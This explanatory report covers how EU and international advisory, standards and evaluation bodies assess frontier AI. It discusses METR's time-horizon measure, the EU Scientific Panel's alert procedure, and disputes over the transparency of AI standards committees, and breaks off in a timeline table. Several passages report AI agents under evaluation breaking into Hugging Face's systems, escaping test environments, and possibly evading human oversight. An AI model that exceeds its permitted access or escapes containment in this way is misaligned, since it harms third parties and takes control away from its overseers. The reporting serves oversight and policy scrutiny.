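# How advisory and standards bodies review new AI capabilities and the tests that measure them

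## The bodies, what they decide, and why new AI capabilities are hard for them

Advisory and standards bodies review frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their work starts when a model does something no earlier model could do, or when someone proposes a new way to test models. They then have to decide what the new capability or test means and what anyone should do about it, though most of them cannot order a developer to do anything.

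On 9 October 2026, one such body, the European Union's Scientific Panel of sixty independent experts, held a special meeting. According to the European Commission (the EU's executive), the meeting covered incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of further AI. The Panel advises on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It cannot fine developers, so its members wrote questions, which by late November had gone into formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers.

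### Four kinds of body

Standards bodies write formal documents by consensus and ballot. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest, and doesn't require unanimity. The international AI committee is SC 42, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC run jointly. Its European counterpart is JTC 21, which the organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Standards are voluntary, but following some European ones brings a legal advantage. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on AI standards, the Commission requests a standard in support of a law, reviews the finished text, and may then cite it in the EU's Official Journal. The result is called a harmonised standard. Anyone who follows it is presumed to conform with the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

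The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, logging, human oversight and robustness. As of May 2026, the standards being drafted covered only "high-risk" AI systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as hiring. For general-purpose models, which include frontier AI, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, but following it brings no presumption of conformity. Existing international standards do not always meet the Act's needs either. ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

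A statutory expert panel is one created by law, such as the Scientific Panel, which was set up under Article 68 of the AI Act. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) lists it as one of three advisory bodies under the Act, alongside the AI Board and an Advisory Forum of industry, civil society and academia. The Panel gives opinions on which models count as posing systemic risk and on how to evaluate them. Its strongest power is to send a qualified alert, a formal warning about a model, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for general-purpose models. The AI Office then decides how to respond.

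Government evaluators run the tests themselves. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the American standards agency. Neither institute is a regulator, and their findings are not binding. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A standard one takes at least one to two weeks at METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff set up access, equip the model with tools, launch about a thousand runs, and then check the suspicious ones by hand for cheating.

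International scientific assessments gather what researchers know and present it to governments. The UN General Assembly set up a panel of forty experts to do this, and in September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief. The brief covers a breach that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), which announced the brief, describes it as separating what the incident shows from what might follow with more capable agents. The brief came out about two months after the breach, which is quick for a panel of that size, and the panel issued it as an "advance unedited version" to have it ready for a gathering of world leaders.

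| Kind of body | Output | Legal force | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body (SC 42, JTC 21) | Formal standards | Voluntary; a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal brings a presumption of conformity | Years: JTC 21 dates from 2021 and expected its first harmonised standards in 2026 |
| Statutory expert panel (EU Scientific Panel) | Opinions, qualified alerts | Advisory; the AI Office decides | Weeks for its first questions; too young for a usual time |
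| Government evaluator (UK AI Security Institute, CAISI) | Test results, reports, guidance | None of its own | At least one to two weeks per evaluation, going by METR's experience |
| International scientific assessment (UN panel) | Briefs and reports | None | About two months for the UN panel's first brief |

### Capabilities and the tests for them

A body may have to review a capability, deciding whether a model can do something and whether that matters. Or it may have to review an evaluation standard, which is an agreed written method for running, analysing or reporting evaluations, and decide whether the method is a sound way to find out what a model can do. The Scientific Panel has both jobs. People often argue about one of these questions while believing they are arguing about the other, and the debate over METR's best-known measure is an example of how this happens.

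METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act over many steps) and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the human time. Written simply, the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

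p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

The 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but that figure depends partly on how the human times were calculated. They are averages over successful attempts only. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with failed attempts included, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put GPT-5's anywhere from one hour to a little over five. The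 doubling time was more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be off if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data could not test. The reanalysis is also a single pseudonymous blog post whose code an AI mostly wrote, though the author has published the code for others to check. A panel that wants to know how good a particular model is should therefore treat the horizon as a wide range, and can rely more on the rate of growth.

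### Delay, deferral and referral

A delay is a decision that comes later than planned or needed, whether or not anyone chose to wait. The New Indian Express reports in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the EU wanted to test Mythos, an Anthropic model, but took months to get access to it after American export control orders. An EU official admitted anonymously that such a delay could happen again.

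Deferral is a deliberate choice to postpone. In 2026 EU lawmakers amended the AI Act before its duties for high-risk systems had taken effect, and moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. *The National Law Review* reported the new dates in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The wait for Mythos was different because nobody chose it or set a date for it to end.

In a referral, a body passes a question to another body for advice or decision. After its October meeting, the Scientific Panel wanted to know about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the Panel referred these questions to the AI Office, which had the legal authority to put them to the companies. Referral tends to take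 time, so a body that refers a question for good reasons may also unintentionally delay the answer.

### How fast the models move

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, shortened the estimated doubling time to 131 days counting from 2023, or 89 days counting from 2024. Two other organisations have since published estimates close to 131 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months. The 89-day estimate is probably a little too short, because in March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about a fifth.

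The latest reading is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026 with far longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

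The difference between these doubling times is large for a committee. The Commission opened its call for Scientific Panel members on 16 June 2025 and established the Panel on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. All of those eleven and a half months went into choosing the experts, and none into reviewing a model. Over that period, the horizon grows about threefold if it doubles every seven months, sevenfold if it doubles every four months, and fifteenfold if it doubles every 89 days.

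### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's chart of time horizons has become famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople posting screenshots of it, often suggesting that models may soon replace much of the human knowledge workforce. METR rejects that interpretation.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people; agents usually work several times faster when they finish. An agent with that horizon may still fail some two-hour tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so they got less done in two hours than an employee who knows the code would. METR also chose tasks that a computer can score, and agents did substantially worse when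 it judged their work as a whole instead. Horizons in other fields show similar exponential trends but start from quite different levels. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used until the November update.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. METR's chart had reached the 16-hour mark in May, yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the tasks in both ranges. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

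Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this proves the benchmark-based charts mislead about both the present and the future. His case about the present is strong, but his claim about the future is weaker. It rests on only four months of data, from June to October, when OpenAI's horizon at the 80% success level grew much more slowly than forecast. Success rates at the task lengths OpenAI published at least doubled in seven months, which could fit a real-world trend that starts much lower but still climbs fast. OpenAI's figures are also its own estimates of how its models perform.

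METR's November update included some messier tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and said that much more work remains. For now, panels have no single number they can trust.

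### The developer holds the evidence

Better measurements would need data on real work, and companies hold most of it. In autumn 2026, four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They concluded that progress there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Outsiders cannot check this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and the evaluators state in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose this. The evaluators add that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

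Anthropic's reason was that the material could help competitors speed up their own research. That may well be true, and it makes the problem harder, because the details a panel needs to judge a new capability can also help a rival build it. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes her, notes that evaluators like METR depend on company policy for access. Critics doubt that an organisation in that position can act as a check on the company it evaluates.

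A regulator can require companies to provide information. The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and if the answers fall short, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. The advisory bodies around the AI Office depend on the information it shares with them. At the Advisory Forum's meeting on 16 November, the AI Office presented its own stocktaking of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

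The AI Office has about 125 staff. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, thinks that is far too few. Thomas Regnier, an EU spokesman, says the rules have already made AI providers hand over information, but he declined to give reporters details, according to The New Indian Express.

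## Who sits on the bodies, and who checks them

The AI Office has so few staff that it needs outside experts, both on the Scientific Panel and in standards committees. The Commission selects individuals for the panel and is accountable for its choices. Nobody chooses a standards committee's membership as a whole, because each country's standards body sends the people who volunteer, usually with an employer paying for their time.

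### Appointed seats

The Scientific Panel can have up to sixty members, who serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. At most three members may share a nationality, and at least 80% must come from the EU or EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). A full panel therefore has at least twenty nationalities and at most twelve members from elsewhere, including the United States and the United Kingdom, where the best-known government evaluators work. The AI Act also requires members to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models, and they must publish declarations of interest.

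Members serve for two years, and the first selection took eleven and a half months. Unless the Commission renews most of them, it will have to open the next call for applications about a year into their term.

Companies can speak through the Advisory Forum. The Commission picked 174 members for two-year terms from more than 700 applicants in industry, academia and civil society, according to a press release from EcoVadis (2026), a sustainability ratings company that won one of the seats. EcoVadis describes its seat as "a direct voice" in turning the law into technical design requirements. The release is promotional, but it makes clear that members represent an interest and aren't expected to be independent of it.

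Appointed advisers aren't necessarily independent either. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, also chairs the supervisory board of the German industrial group Siemens. His envoy post is unpaid and runs until the end of March 2027, and he is writing a report for the Commission on AI infrastructure, advanced AI and the use of AI in industry. In June 2026 four civil society organisations complained about the appointment and asked the Commission to revoke it. One of their researchers said that Snabe has direct financial interests in new data centres and in looser AI rules. According to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*, which cites Politico, critics also pointed out that Siemens had lobbied to take products covered by EU machinery rules out of the AI Act.

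The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, took up the complaint. According to her case page, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), dated 12 November, she is examining whether the Commission properly identified, assessed and managed any conflict of interest. She has not yet made a finding. In its defence, the Commission says Snabe's report will be public and open to scrutiny. Readers will be able to check his arguments, but they won't easily see which options he left out. The Commission has also withheld documents about the appointment from members of the European Parliament and from Politico. Outsiders still have much more to examine here than in a standards committee, because there is one named person, one authority that chose him and a file that an investigator can open.

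### Seats in a standards committee

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, which vote on finished drafts. Individual experts write the drafts in the working groups of JTC 21, the European AI standards committee. Anyone who wants to take part has to go through a national body. The Commission sends observers, who explain the law and point out problems but neither vote nor draft. In February 2026 it had seven officials registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act.

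Four organisations that receive EU funding represent groups that might otherwise be missing: Small Business Standards, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). They have no vote. Companies have no formal vote either, but their staff can join the national committees that decide how a country votes.

The four can still hold important positions. Small Business Standards convenes the working group that drafts some of the main standards for the AI Act, covering risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS seems mostly to monitor the work. On average, the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, and Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million in action grants. That money has to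 cover all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. A Commission evaluation from June 2025 found that long procedures and the cost of taking part were among their main difficulties. Large companies can more easily pay engineers to attend meetings for years.

### How much weight companies carry in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that researches corporate lobbying, investigated who writes the AI standards and published its findings in January 2025 as *Bias baked in*. The report draws on social media, public documents and interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. The group concludes that the tech industry dominates the committee and that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google are deeply involved. It argues that civil society and independent experts are outnumbered and short of money.

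An unsigned web article about the investigation, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, reports 23 people from academia (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%), which implies a total of about 144. These figures are second-hand. CEN and CENELEC would not disclose the participants, so the researchers who made the original count had to piece together the membership from other sources. This made people who advertise their standards work on LinkedIn easier to find than people who never mention it.

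JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent its own questionnaire to the experts in March 2025. According to the Commission's summary, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of them. The two counts may be closer than they look, because academia and civil society came to a quarter in the first count, and the questionnaire adds public authorities and "independents" to them. A self-employed consultant whose only client is a software company could fairly tick "independent", even though a lobbying researcher could fairly count that person as corporate. The Commission gives neither a response rate nor a breakdown by group, and the full results are on an internal platform that outsiders can't access.

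Headcounts are also a poor measure of who shapes the text, since a few people with time to write drafts can matter more than many who attend occasionally. The European Commission accepts that industry plays a central role and considers this reasonable, because turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the result. That argument is persuasive for something like the format of a log file, but less so for deciding when a hiring system is biased, where job applicants have as much at stake as the vendor. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory objects that standards bodies are handling fundamental rights and fairness for the first time.

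CEN and CENELEC's answer, which the Commission attached to its reply, deals mostly with procedure. Their rules keep working documents inside the organisations, but every draft goes through a public enquiry before the vote, and anyone may comment through a national body. They also say they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers, but an outsider cannot learn from any of this who employs the drafters.

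### The Ombudsman's inquiry

When Corporate Europe Observatory first asked for the member list and the minutes, the European Commission (2025) replied in January 2025 that they were on an internal platform and could not be made public for reasons of data protection and copyright. In May, the Observatory formally requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which Small Business Standards convenes. The Commission answered in August that it did not hold them.

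By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, whose *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025) dates the complaint to 16 July 2025 and the opening of the inquiry to 26 September. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit, so the inquiry looked at how the Commission oversees them. Anjinho (2025), the Ombudsman, sent the Commission questions and asked to inspect documents by 27 October.

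The Commission said in its written reply of 12 February 2026 that several officials can log in to the internal platform, but that the platform records only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission has no official statistics on whom the experts work for, so someone would have to collect their affiliations before it could publish them.

Much of the disagreement is about when a standard becomes law. In the James Elliott Construction case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In the Public.Resource.Org case of 2024, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the whole process of developing standards should be open. The Commission replies that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it,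 so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It adds that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

The Commission also rejected copying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said that applying this rule to JTC 21 would shut out AI providers and their expertise. This is a good argument against banning conflicts, but the complaint also asked for disclosure, which would let engineers keep their seats while the public knows who funds those seats. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Publishing the drafts might reduce the two bodies' sales, but a list of employers seems unlikely to reduce them much.

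Anjinho was not satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the work, but pointed out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The 2024 ruling therefore doesn't settle the matter for either side. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

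On 27 November, more than sixteen months after the complaint, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent and to ensure that the organisations writing them help. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request, which does not bind the Commission because an Ombudsman can't overrule the institutions she investigates.

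Work on the standards continued during the inquiry. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 2 December, reports that the Official Journal has cited the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. Companies that follow it are now presumed to conform with that part of the law. Working Group 2 handles quality management, and Corporate Europe Observatory had requested its minutes a year and a half earlier. By the Commission's own reasoning, the standard is now part of EU law and the public has a right to read it, but that right doesn't cover the record of who argued for what or which alternatives the group rejected.

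### What independence rules can and cannot fix

The Commission is right that a committee without developers would lose knowledge it can't easily replace. Much of what is known about frontier models comes from building them, or from testing them with the builder's permission. METR's researchers, for instance, learned about Anthropic's pace by working inside the company. People with that experience would be useful on the Scientific Panel, and the Act's independence rule would probably let them in, because METR doesn't provide AI models. But METR depends on developers for access, and a rule about providers doesn't cover that dependence.

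Recusal means a member steps aside when a matter involves their interests. It works well when the matter concerns one company. If a former OpenAI employee sits out a discussion of an OpenAI model, a panel of sixty still has plenty of members. But a decision about how to measure a capability in general affects every developer, so a strict rule would exclude most of the people who have recently worked at any of them.

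Disclosure lets those people keep taking part and lets everyone else judge what they say. A reader with a list of employers can notice if most of the support for an easy test comes from companies that would have to pass it. The list has to be detailed enough to show this, which is why the complaint asked for consultants' clients as well as experts' affiliations. Even a thorough declaration covers only past and present ties, and someone may be just as careful not to offend a company they hope to join.

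How well a balance rule works depends on which categories it counts. The Panel's quotas concern nationality, so sixty people who had all once worked for the same developer could satisfy them. In JTC 21, more seats for civil society would help only if the people in them could afford to attend and had the skills to argue over technical drafts.

The Commission can also check the standards themselves rather than the people who write them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials from its digital department and in-house research centre reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the AI Act, which the Commission had not helped write. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. But if a standard meets the legal requirements, the Commission may not interfere with its technical content, even though there can be several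 ways to meet a requirement, some much easier on companies than others.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards that takes up some of these complaints. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, it would strengthen the duty of standards bodies to include small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, and add transparency and accountability requirements. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that national bodies would also have to make participation cheaper for small firms. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must still approve the proposal.

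## How a new capability reaches a body's agenda

A panel can review a new capability only after somebody has raised it. In the EU, this can happen in five main ways: a model crosses a numerical threshold, its developer notifies the authorities, the developer reports that something has gone wrong, the Scientific Panel's own members raise an alert, or a national authority asks for help. The first three depend on the developer, which is a weakness when the developer hasn't noticed what its model can do.

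### Training compute and the developer's notification

The AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) used in training. A model above this threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and so to be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers of these models have extra duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

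A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens comes to about 9.6 × 10^24, just under the line. With 9 trillion tokens it comes to about 1.08 × 10^25, just over.

The threshold's main advantage is that developers can do this calculation before training starts. Article 52 of the Act gives them two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold, or once they know that it will. They don't have to run an evaluation first or settle what its results mean.

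But compute is a poor guide to what is new. The two models in the example would probably behave almost identically. A developer can also get more out of the same compute with better data, or improve a finished model by giving it better tools. Once all of a company's main models are above the compute threshold, it no longer helps identify the one that has done something unexpected. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as the size of the model and its dataset or the number of registered users, but someone first has to draw attention to that model.

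The notification also relies on the developer's own count. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute and evaluation results.

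### Incident reports

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. These reports need less interpretation than a compute count because they describe something that has already happened, but they are limited by what the developer knows about it.

In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents in which their agents escaped from test environments. She said the reports didn't give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She also explained that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

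Incident reports miss any capability that hasn't yet caused trouble. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, argued that regulators should focus on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. She warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

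Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model still in testing, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Some legal experts think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who took a middle position. The official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

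If the official is right, a model could show a dangerous new ability in a test, stay contained, and never lead to an incident report. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises a broader reading by Farrell, in which the Act addresses the risk of cyberattacks over a model's whole life, including training, provided the developer plans to release the model in the EU. The difference matters a great deal for early warning because developers usually see a new capability first in their own tests.

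### Requests from national authorities

A market surveillance authority, the national agency that checks products on sale in its country, can ask the Scientific Panel for help. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs how the Panel works, sets the rules. The authority sends its request to the AI Office and must show that the help is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, taking into account the Panel's workload and whether every member state has effective access to the experts. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur, the member who leads the work, and two contributors. The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses.

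This route suits a product already on the market that a national inspector can't assess alone, but it is much less likely to pick up a capability that first appears in a laboratory in California.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office, as Mondaq points out, and a well-supported complaint can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry. These companies use the model every day and may notice early that it has changed. However, they have to allege that the developer broke the Act, and a surprising new ability is not in itself a violation.

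Some governments want a faster process for emergencies. Before an EU leaders' summit on AI, Finland and Estonia called for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents. Hungary wanted a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, and a team of independent evaluators who already had security clearance. *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* (caleaeuropeana.ro) reports both proposals, citing Politico.

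### The qualified alert, step by step

The qualified alert is the only route that independent experts can start themselves. Several articles of the AI Act govern it, and the 2025 Regulation sets more detailed rules.

1. The Panel needs reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51.
2. Members may start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative. If at least three of them ask, the Chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties, whose conclusions the Panel must make public.
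3. At least a simple majority of the members must approve the alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel of sixty.
4. The alert must give the developer's contact details, the relevant facts and the reasons for concern. The Panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it.
5. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act under Articles 91 to 93. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
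6. Before acting, the AI Office informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Panel's secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures.

Those measures start with a binding request for information under Article 91. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, and it can then require corrective measures or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk under Article 52, which imposes the extra duties.

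"Reason to suspect" is a sensibly low bar, because experts who had to prove a danger before warning of it would usually warn too late. The two-week limit is short by the standards of EU procedure, but it covers only the decision to do something. The Regulation sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation, and if the AI Office asks the Panel for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the answer arrives. The AI safety team, one of six in the AI Office, had 38 people in July 2026, according to an official quoted by Soares.

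The Regulation gives members little incentive to use this power. Rapporteurs and contributors are paid for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so experts who start an alert themselves apparently work unpaid. They may also never learn why their alert failed, because the Regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons for refusing a request for information but not for closing an alert.

There seems to be no public record of any qualified alert as of the start of December 2026. The European Commission's page on the Panel, updated on 5 November, lists none, and its report on the Panel's 23 November meeting doesn't mention one. The Panel could still have sent an alert that wasn't made public. The Commission must publish the Panel's opinions and recommendations, unless they would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests, but the Regulation doesn't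 specify whether this duty extends to alerts.

### How the Panel gets evidence from a developer

To write a convincing alert, the Panel may need documents that only the developer has. It can't demand them directly, so a rapporteur has to ask the AI Office, with the authorisation of at least a third of the members (twenty on a full panel). The rapporteur must show in the request that they can't do the task without the information and are asking for no more than they need.

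The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking the developer's trade secrets into account. It may refuse, giving reasons. If it agrees, it can prepare a decision for the Commission to send the developer a binding request. After the documents arrive, the AI Office can still withhold them from the Panel if it foresees a risk to confidentiality or data security. It must report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and what it decides, which lets member states notice if it refuses too often.

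The one-third rule isn't much of an obstacle by itself, since twenty experts who take a danger seriously should be able to find one another. The restriction on who may read the answer could cause more trouble, because only the rapporteur and contributors, normally three people, get access, and only for a limited time. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of those voting for it would have to trust their colleagues about evidence they hadn't seen themselves.

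Members who want to investigate a model on their own initiative also need the cooperation of the AI Office, the body they are trying to alert. Only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can request information, and the AI Office provides the secretariat together with the Commission's research centre. The AI Office would probably welcome the help, but an alert about something it had overlooked, or would rather not pursue, would have to rely mainly on public evidence.

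The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the EU on ethics, also works on request or on its own initiative. It published advice on the next phase of AI in November 2026. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a separate service gathers knowledge and provides analysis for the group. Scientific Panel members who start an alert themselves have no equivalent guarantee of research support.

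### Ten months without a panel

Duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only a year later. Alerts were supposed to help during that year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* on 23 July that the Commission would rely on the Panel to monitor models in the meantime, and that the AI Office considered itself able to act on alerts from August. The arrangement was also meant to encourage companies to sign the voluntary code of practice.

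The panel that was supposed to send the alerts could not have been in place by August, when the duties began. The Commission had published its call for members, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), less than seven weeks earlier, and applications stayed open until 14 September. So when Bertuzzi reported the plan, it depended on a panel whose members the Commission had not yet started to choose.

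By the end of October, Zenner (2025) expected the Panel to start work in 2026. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, wrote that hundreds of people had applied. He complained that member states had pressed the Commission into adopting national quotas, which made it harder to pick the people who knew most about advanced models. Finding a qualified expert from each country may also have slowed the selection, though he doesn't claim that it did.

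The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the sixty members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties began, so the Panel existed for only the last 62 days of the year it was supposed to cover.

The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had meanwhile quietly hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs that models might evade human oversight. This gave the AI Office some of the expertise it lacked. But contractors work on what the client asks for, and they can't send a qualified alert that the AI Office must answer within two weeks.

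It is hard to say how much difference the missing panel made. The AI Office had few formal tools that year, so an alert could have warned it of a danger without giving it the means to compel a developer to respond. Most of the large developers signed the code anyway. The clearest missed opportunity for an alert was probably in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos showed new cyber capabilities and the EU could not get access to the model for months.

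### From the Hugging Face disclosure to the October meeting

The Panel had existed for six weeks when the Hugging Face intrusion occurred. An attack by AI agents that were being tested was about as clear a trigger as a panel on systemic risk could expect. The table lists the main steps that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Days since disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 0 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
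| 2 August | 17 | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 29 August | 44 | The AI Office sends its first binding information requests |
| 17 September | 63 | The AI Board meets, with a briefing on AI incidents on its draft agenda |
| 21 September | 67 | The UN's scientific panel publishes its brief on the incident |
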